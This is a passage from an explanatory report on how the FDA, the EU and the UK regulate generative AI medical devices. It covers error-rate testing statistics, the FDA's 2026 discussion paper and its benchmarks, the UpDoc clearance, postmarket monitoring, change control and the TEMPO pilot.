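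| Test with no serious errors | Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cases, 1 run each | – | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 300 cases, 10 runs each | 0.2 | 1,071 | 0.28% |
| 300 cases, 10 runs each | 0.8 | 366 | 0.82% |
| 300 cases, 100 runs each | 0.8 | 374 | 0.80% |
| 300 cases, 10 runs each | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

Going from 10 runs per case to 100 multiplies the cost by ten and adds the equivalent of eight cases. The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is only approximate when there are no errors. A test without errors also can't be used to estimate the correlation between runs, because every run produces an acceptable answer. A cautious reviewer would therefore assume a correlation of 1 and count 300 cases.

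Repeated runs are still needed to find out whether errors are systematic or intermittent, and therefore whether voting or a second opinion could help. A reasonable compromise is to run all 3,000 cases once and a random 300 of them nine more times, for 5,700 runs in total.

The bound also applies only to the mix of patients in the test. If one breathless patient in 200 has a clot in the lung, 3,000 representative cases include about 15 such patients. If the device gets all 15 right, that shows only that its error rate for this group is probably below 18%. The maker needs to test extra cases of the rare and dangerous conditions and analyze them separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

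The bound should be set from the hazard analysis. Suppose a regulator would accept one serious injury per 100,000 uses, and one in ten uncaught errors causes such an injury. If clinicians catch 90% of serious errors, the device may make one serious error per 1,000 uses, and the maker can demonstrate this with 3,000 error-free test cases. If clinicians catch only half, the limit is one per 5,000 uses, and the maker needs 15,000 error-free cases. A maker that assumes clinicians catch 90% when they catch only half could therefore test 12,000 too few cases.

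### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's main attempt to deal with these problems is the discussion paper it released on August 18, 2026. The FDA describes the paper, which is not guidance, as a request for early input that does not change policy, set expectations for the evidence in future submissions, or settle whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper has 26 questions, and the agency took comments under docket FDA-2026-N-7874 until October 19. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

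The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices opens with a grid for judging risk. One axis describes what a function does and how independently, from giving information that does not direct anyone to act, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) is the most detailed account of the paper and includes some of the FDA's examples. It was published by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs the emergency department is high, although both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower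 than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. A product may also be riskier when patients use it, since they are less able to judge the answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asks about conversations that become more directive over time, and about harm from sending too many or too few people to emergency care.

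Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with ISO 14971, since less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more probable. The comparison is only partly right, because independence affects d, the share of errors somebody catches, but not e, how often the device is wrong. Triage tools with error rates of 1% and 10% would occupy the same place on the grid. This is acceptable if the grid only determines how much evidence a maker has to provide, which seems to be the intention. The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) mentions an adjustment that helps with silent errors: a function that only reports a measurement can still be risky if users cannot tell whether the measurement is correct.

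Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid does not settle which functions are devices, what evidence each region requires, or how it relates to the existing Classes I (low risk) to III (high risk). Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later.

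### Ten things to benchmark

For evaluation before sale, the FDA draws on how physicians train and qualify. Nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might meet, so medical boards test a range of abilities and then supervise practice. A device would similarly undergo benchmarking, which means standardized tests outside clinical care, and then clinical confirmation. Both would apply to the finished product, including its prompts, retrieval and interface, because good results for a foundation model alone don't establish that a product built on it is safe.

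Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements, from which a maker would choose according to the product's use and risk.

| Group | Element | Examples of what a test would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | Time until the device sends a worsening patient for care; false reassurance |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Attempts to trick the device; gradual drift in long conversations; needless refusals |
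| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Follow-up questions, missing diagnoses, settling too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
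| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity for different readers, coercive wording, undue trust in the device |
| Generalizability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agents only | Acting safely | Noticing tool errors, asking a person before irreversible steps |

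The robustness element covers most of the comparisons that "consistency" can refer to, and a maker should report them separately. The maker should also report these results alongside those for knowledge and escalation, case by case, because the hypothetical System A, which makes only systematic errors, would get full marks for repeated runs.

Calibration may be the hardest part to pass, given how poorly Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence matched its accuracy on the ultrasound questions. Deferral matters more for patients, because it determines which answers reach them. It would help if makers reported how many serious errors remain after the device defers, and for how many patients it deferred.

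Public test sets also have problems, which the FDA acknowledges in its paper. The questions may have been in a model's training data, the best models may all score near the top, and the cases may not resemble a clinic's patients. WSGR notes that the agency asks whether independent organizations could keep secret test sets to address the first problem. Device makers seldom know what their foundation model was trained on, so the FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer would confidentially describe its training data and known failures. Innolitics quotes the agency as doubting that developers have much reason to contribute.

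Testing such a device also means grading thousands of answers. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025) describes a trade-off between rigor, practicality and scale in choosing among benchmarks, human reviewers and model-based evaluation. The FDA's paper seems to allow a language model as the grader, since it says its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics is enthusiastic about model grading and gives the example of people annotating 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, with a model judging the rest.

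That works for common faults but not for rare ones. If serious errors occur in 0.1% of reports, the 1,000 that people read contain about one, too few to measure how many the grading model misses. If the model misses half and flags no serious errors in 3,000 cases, the result supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the error rate rather than 0.1%. A better check is to plant several hundred plausible but serious errors among the answers and count how many the grading model finds.

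### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Clinical confirmation is supposed to show how the product performs with real patients and users, which benchmarks cannot do. Innolitics and Lenz both list five forms of it, and a prospective study would not always be necessary. The forms differ a good deal in which silent errors they could expose.

In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on stored inputs from real patients. This is cheap, and the maker can use the patients' later diagnoses to identify wrong answers. But if the device outputs a question, such as whether the patient's calf is swollen, the maker can't answer it unless someone recorded that information.

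In a shadow deployment, the device processes live cases, but its outputs are hidden from the people providing care. The maker can run each case several times without confusing anyone, which makes shadow deployment a good way to measure repeatability on real inputs. It can't be used to measure whether clinicians would catch the device's errors, because clinicians never see the outputs.

Trained actors can test the device over a whole conversation by playing standardized patients, much as they do for medical students. An actor can present the same case many times with small changes, but each conversation takes time, and a few dozen cases provide little information about rare errors.

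Clinicians can also judge the device's answers on real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from. For questions with several acceptable answers, the agency suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with "a median clinician in practice". Matching the median clinician on average provides less assurance than it appears to, because a device repeats its systematic errors in every clinic that uses it.

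Only a prospective study, in which people use the device's output, measures clinicians and device together. It is also the most direct way to estimate d. Counting reported problems would miss the errors that nobody caught, so researchers would need an independent review of all the cases or of a large random sample.

### Nobody has said where the pass mark comes from

The FDA asks makers and researchers how to choose sample sizes for clinical confirmation. Lenz argues that a more basic question, how to write design inputs for generative devices, should come before any discussion of risk grids and testing methods. Design inputs are the written requirements for what a product must do, and a device maker normally derives its pass marks from them. The discussion paper acknowledges that generative devices give varied outputs and may change continuously, but does not discuss how to write design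 inputs for them.

The objection is strong. "The answer must be correct" cannot be tested for a summary that could take a thousand acceptable forms, and a device could meet "95% of answers must be acceptable" while missing every patient with a clot in the lung, provided such patients are rare enough. Calculating an error rate from the tolerable harm is one way to set a limit for serious errors, but somebody must still decide how much harm is tolerable, define "serious" before the test, and supply an honest figure for d. Requirements for consistency could follow the same pattern, for example that the recommended urgency must never differ by more than one level between runs of the same case. No finite test can prove "never", so this requirement would also have to be written as a limit on how often such differences occur.

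The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

UpDoc, a California company, has an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company announced FDA clearance for what it called the first software device with patient-facing language models. Yet a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled devices.

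The agency's records go some way toward explaining this. In a letter dated December 23, 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc as K253281 through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The earlier product was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator into which patients type their readings. (Both fall under a regulation for lung-function calculators, which the agency also uses for drug dose calculators.)

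A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients can then report their readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took to the UpDoc Agent by voice or chat. A separate part of the software computes the next dose from the clinician's rule. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, which is 6 units for a 30-unit dose. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not list, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

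The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable." The review relied on software documentation and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The company's summary also lists cybersecurity testing. The decision summary doesn't mention generative AI or a language model, but it requires later changes under the approved plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic.

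The two statements most likely conflict because they use different definitions. The FDA's term "GenAI-enabled device" refers to products in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. In UpDoc, the language model apparently conducts the conversation while fixed rules produce the dose, so the agency may not count UpDoc as one. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* interprets the public evidence the same way, as a conversational interface around a clinician's protocol. Alternatively, the spokesperson may have overlooked the product, or reviewers may have treated the chat feature as just another way to enter data.

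On any of these readings, the clearance is a poor precedent for letting a model make medical decisions, though it better supports keeping models away from them. The 20% limit and the lock reduce the harm from one wrong entry even if nobody notices it, which is the right kind of protection against errors that are hard to detect.

The conversation can still cause harm. If a patient says her glucose was 115 and the agent records 150, the rule will correctly compute a dose from the wrong number. If she mentions feeling "a bit shaky" and the agent records no symptoms, the lock won't engage. She could spot a wrong reading in the app's log, and a plan that averages several readings would reduce the effect of one mistake. But the decision summary has no figure for how often the agent records something wrongly, or whether it records the same sentence the same way twice. This would be easy to test,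 because the right answer is what the patient said.

The terms used to describe other products can easily mislead. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports the September clearance of software built on a foundation model. The software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray but does not write text. Software that drafts whole radiology reports has so far received only breakthrough designation, which several makers hold and which does not permit them to sell the product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), a company announcement from late November, reports a recent example.

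### Software that no device regulator reviews

Most medical use of language models takes place outside this system. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether a software function is a device. Some companies deliberately keep their products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by handling administrative work, and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig.

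In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that analyzes a user's data and gives personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission. UpDoc did need one because it tells people how much insulin to take, even though its doses come from fixed rules. The difference makes sense because a wrong insulin dose can be dangerous, but it means that the product with the less constrained output went through less review.

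General chatbots are a larger gap, because people ask them whether to go to the emergency department but their makers do not sell them as devices. Other products are in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy by phone.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

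The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It moves to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. An independent organization called a notified body must assess any product in Class IIa or above. A tool that decides whether a breathless patient can stay at home could well be in Class III, where makers generally have to run clinical investigations. UpDoc reached the US market as a Class II device without any clinical testing, but an insulin product would probably be harder to get approved in the EU.

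The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need a notified body. Among other things, they must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This requirement is closer to a legal standard for consistency than anything in the FDA's paper, though the Act doesn't set a number of runs or a pass mark. The people overseeing the devices must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

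These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2, 2028, and in December it proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly. A maker planning a launch should check which text is in force.

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Under these rules, much software that informs a clinician's decision falls into Class I, so its maker can declare that it complies without outside assessment. The government said in 2022 that it would move riskier software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, and Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's mark.

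Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, are likely to count as medical devices if they use generative AI to summarize, and should then have at least Class I registration. In the United States, a similar scribe may not count as a device. The British approach is stricter in this respect, but Class I registration requires only the maker's own declaration, so no outside body has to check whether the scribe would write the same note twice from the same consultation.

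## Monitoring a device after approval

Testing before sale misses some rare errors, so regulators also rely on reports of problems once a device is in use. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Clinicians and patients can also report problems. Such reporting works well for an infusion pump that stops overnight, because a nurse hears the alarm and an engineer can open the same pump the next morning.

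Suppose a breathless man with a clot in his lung uses a triage tool and is told to book a routine appointment. Two days later he collapses, and doctors at another hospital find the clot. They have little reason to ask about advice he got from a program earlier that week. Even if he mentions it and somebody files a report, the maker may enter the same description of his symptoms and get the right answer.

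For a report to be useful, someone must notice the error, link it to the software and be able to reproduce it. The losses at each step multiply. Suppose a device makes 1,000 serious errors. If people notice 20% of them, link half of those to the device and report half of the linked ones, the maker receives 50 reports. If the model makes each of these errors on only 10% of runs, five reruns will miss it 59% of the time. The maker could then close about 30 of the 50 reports because it could not reproduce the problem.

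The number of reports is also hard to interpret. A rise may mean that the device got worse, that more people are using it, or that clinicians have learned what to look for. Pooling reports does help reveal systematic errors, since a clinic that sees two clots a year cannot recognize a pattern that may be obvious across a thousand clinics.

The American Hospital Association wrote to the FDA in December 2025 about measuring how AI devices perform in real use. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it asked the agency to update adverse event reporting to better capture problems such as algorithmic instability. This would make known problems easier to count, but a nurse who sees only one answer to a question can't tell that another run would have given a different one.

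### What a record has to hold

Investigators can reconstruct an answer only if the product saved everything that could have affected it.

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Product release, dated model version and the service that ran it | Versions differ, and so can two services that offer the same version |
| Complete prompt, including hidden instructions | A changed instruction, or even a new date, can change the answer |
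| Earlier turns of the conversation and any stored notes | The error may have started with an old mistake |
| Text of retrieved documents and results from tools, with times | A saved link may later lead to a revised guideline |
| Temperature, reasoning setting and random seed, where available | A rerun needs the same conditions |
| Raw output and what appeared on the screen | Other software may have cut or misread the answer |
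| What the user did next | This shows whether the error affected care |

A missed cancer may come to light 18 months later, when the supplier may already have shut down the model. Investigators could not then reproduce the model's answer, but they could still tell from the log whether it had the wrong facts or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. If the model is still available, they should run the prompt many times with different seeds to tell whether the error is systematic or intermittent.

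### Looking for errors that nobody reported

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 suggests three kinds of monitoring that do not depend on someone filing a report. As Innolitics describes them, makers could rerun the benchmarks and check the results against the thresholds the device met before sale, have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift.

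Repeating the benchmarks is the easiest form of monitoring to automate, but a passing threshold can hide a decline. If the threshold is 90% and the device originally scored 95%, an update that lowers the score to 91% still passes, although at least 4% of the cases went from right to wrong. Comparing the results case by case would reveal this, but not a systematic error on a kind of patient that the benchmark doesn't include.

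Reviewers can find such errors by checking real answers, but they need a large sample. Suppose a device makes a serious error in 0.1% of its 100,000 uses a year. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains one serious error on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If an update doubled the error rate, the sample would contain about two, which could easily happen by chance at the old rate. With 9,000 answers and an alarm at 15 serious errors, the maker would have a 79% chance of detecting the doubling and a 4% chance of a false alarm. These figures assume that the reviewers recognize every error, which is unlikely when the advice looks reasonable and they don't know what happened to the patient. Reviewers would use their time better if they reviewed extra cases of dangerous conditions and checked patients' later diagnoses.

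A simple way to detect drift is to track the share of patients the device sends to the emergency department, though this can miss dangerous errors that affect few patients. If the device normally sends 10% of 2,000 patients a week, chance alone typically moves the weekly figure by about 0.7 percentage points, so a fall to 7% would stand out. The cause could be a model update or the end of the flu season, and fixed control questions would help to tell which. But if ten of the patients it normally sends had a clot in the lung, and after an update it sent all ten home, the share would fall only to 9.5%, which is within normal variation.

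The agency also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. They could read every answer instead of a sample. Innolitics has proposed a nightly test in which a frontier model generates synthetic cases for each site, and software works out the right answers and compares them with the device's. This test would probably catch a sudden change in the device's behavior, but either approach could miss an error that the device shares with the model used to monitor it.

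### Accepting more uncertainty before approval

This part of the paper is mainly about whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after approval. The FDA might let a maker sell a product after a smaller study if the maker agreed to check the product closely in use.

The FDA already has final guidance, which RAPS describes, on when its reviewers may accept greater uncertainty about some types of application. An article in the National Law Review gives the FDA's reasons for doing so with breakthrough devices, which treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions: earlier access may bring larger public health benefits, patients may be more willing to accept uncertainty, and it may be appropriate to collect further data after sale. Patients' willingness to accept uncertainty is a weaker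 reason for a triage tool, because its users often do not know whether they have a serious condition. Lenz adds that the FDA's device center has in practice been reluctant to accept greater uncertainty.

Innolitics argues strongly for monitoring devices after approval. A premarket study tests one version on one population, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring continues as the product changes, and it can find failures that nobody thought to test for. The argument has merit, although Innolitics's own clients would save money. Real use supplies far more cases than any affordable study, including rare diseases and unusual ways of describing symptoms. Delaying a product's launch also harms patients if the product is better than the care they would otherwise get.

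The main objection to relying on monitoring is that patients are exposed to errors that a larger study would have found before approval. Suppose a device makes serious errors in 1% of uses, a rate that an error-free test of 300 cases barely rules out. At 100,000 uses a year, it makes about 83 serious errors a month. Suppose also that clinicians review 200 random answers a month, which contain two serious errors on average, and recognize one of them. If the maker acts after the third recognized error, the device will have made about 250 serious errors over about three months. If the reviewers recognize only one error in ten, it will have made about 1,250 over 15 months. A premarket test of 3,000 cases would almost certainly have exposed the problem before any patient used the device.

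Monitoring therefore makes up for a smaller study only if it produces usable data. The consumer group CSPI, commenting on the FDA's 2018 draft guidance on uncertainty, called it reasonable for the acceptable amount of uncertainty to depend partly on whether collecting postmarket data is feasible. By that standard, accepting a smaller study in exchange for monitoring looks better for some generative products than for others. The maker of an app that records spoken glucose readings can measure its error rate directly by comparing a sample of entries with the recordings. The maker of a triage tool may never learn that someone the tool sent home went to a hospital the next day. Linking such a tool's advice to hospital records would have to be a condition of approval, because a promise to monitor it would otherwise mean little.

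### When the maker plans the change

Devices also change after approval, and a new FDA review of every change would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency review some changes in advance. In the original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how each could affect safety. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

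The plan for a triage tool might allow the maker to switch to a newer dated version of the tool's foundation model. It could require the maker to run both versions five times on each of 3,000 cases and keep the old one if the new one made more serious errors or was less consistent on emergencies. Careful developers already run such regression tests, but the plan would make them a commitment to the regulator.

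Such a plan works when the device maker decides when to switch. But a supplier can change a model, or the servers that run it, without the maker knowing. Lenz points out that under US quality rules a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any device that learns continuously, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate. For patients, a device whose supplier keeps updating the underlying model without notice may be much like one that learns continuously.

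The discussion paper includes a question about how makers should detect and respond to these updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls. A contract could require several months' notice and continued access to the old version. Technical controls could include requesting a fixed version and testing it every night. Nightly tests only find a change after it happens, so at 100,000 uses a year, about 270 patients could use the changed device before the next test, and more if the test questions miss the problem. The maker also needs to decide in advance what happens when a test fails, such as locking the triage function and sending patients to a nurse.

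Staying on one model version solves the problem only until the supplier retires it. If the replacement fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer has to find another model, fix the product or take it off the market. If the plan covers only successful upgrades, it leaves out this case, which is the hardest.

The FDA has not settled how closely it should supervise changes to a device after approval. Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from letting manufacturers keep their own records of a change to requiring FDA authorization beforehand. It might be sensible to supervise a change more closely if it can alter what a patient is told to do, since even a new output format can do that if other software misreads it.

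### What model suppliers would disclose

The FDA has proposed voluntary files on foundation models, which it calls master files. A device maker could refer to one in an application with the supplier's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like to see, among other things, the model's training data, known failures, architecture, results for different patient groups, the availability of audit logs and commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that a file would not authorize a model for any medical use.

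The update commitments would improve consistency the most, but they also give suppliers a reason to stay out. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but a supplier would still have to keep an old version running or delay a security fix while medical customers test it. A company that sells one model to many industries may not think the medical market is worth the trouble, and the FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics hopes that suppliers will see disclosure as a way to win medical customers. Large device makers could probably push for this in their contracts, but small ones would have less bargaining power.

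A file can also become outdated. If it describes a model's March version but devices are running the June version, reviewers may rely on evidence about a different model. Each file would need to list the exact versions it covers and specify how soon the supplier must report a change.

### More than 500 comments

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views on how to regulate these devices. Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden.

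The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. It supports using the FDA's risk grid to guide evidence and postmarket monitoring, but not as a new way of classifying devices. It worries that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories rather than actual risk. It also wants tests of specific clinical tasks instead of claims about general "competency", and asks for examples of when a shadow deployment would provide enough evidence.

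In an objection that bears directly on silent failures, the Chamber says the FDA should not presume that a product is riskier because patients use it, and should look at the safeguards between the output and the clinical decision. This is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's visit. But when a patient at home asks whether to go to the emergency department, nobody reviews the answer before the patient acts on it, so the Chamber's own test would make that product high risk.

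The AMA calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is compatible with either position on the premarket trade-off. The provider groups in Vaidya's report want to make developers responsible, which would have developers do most of the monitoring. The FDA also asks what clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should contribute.

Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can monitor the device alone. The manufacturer can see the device's answers to thousands of patients but usually not what happened to those patients afterward. The hospital knows which of its patients came back with a clot, for example, but may not have the device's logs. Someone has to match the two sets of records, whoever is legally responsible, and the law would have to permit it.

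Part of this dispute predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) covers comments that followed the FDA's first advisory meeting on the subject. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued that the agency's existing premarket and postmarket powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the FDA needed to update its pathways. Lenz thinks the new paper's postmarket ideas may require additional legal powers, but its premarket ideas seem to fit within existing processes.

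### A pilot that already makes the trade

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected US companies skip premarket authorization while they collect real-world data. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the devices must work alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not pose a potential for serious risk. They are for patients in ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

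The agency does this through enforcement discretion, agreeing not to enforce certain requirements. If a company asks and the FDA agrees, these can also include the usual research rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, the agency expects companies to use their data to apply for authorization later. The FDA suggests that they propose performance goals, a statistical plan, and interim reports on adverse events and new risks, for example every six months.

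FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names Dexcom as the first participant, on July 22, and states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses. The pilot had four participants by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Two of them have products that use generative AI: Limbic's therapy agent and Cadence's HypertensionOS, which helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. The pilot may therefore bring generative products to patients before the FDA has authorized any device that it counts as generative.

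The data may show whether these products help on average, but average results can hide serious errors. Suppose 1,000 patients use a blood pressure tool and five get far too high a dose, which lowers their pressure by an extra 40 points and makes them faint. The average falls by another 0.2 points, so the tool looks slightly more effective. The fainting would appear in an interim report only if someone linked it to the tool's advice. A log of every recommendation, matched to later falls and hospital visits, would be a much better way to find such cases, though the FDA's list of suggested information does not specifically include one.

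The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* reports that health care organizations must obtain patients' consent and tell them that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that certain data will go to the agency. It also reports that taking part does not indicate whether the FDA will later authorize a device. What happens to the device and its patients if the data are inconclusive remains unspecified.
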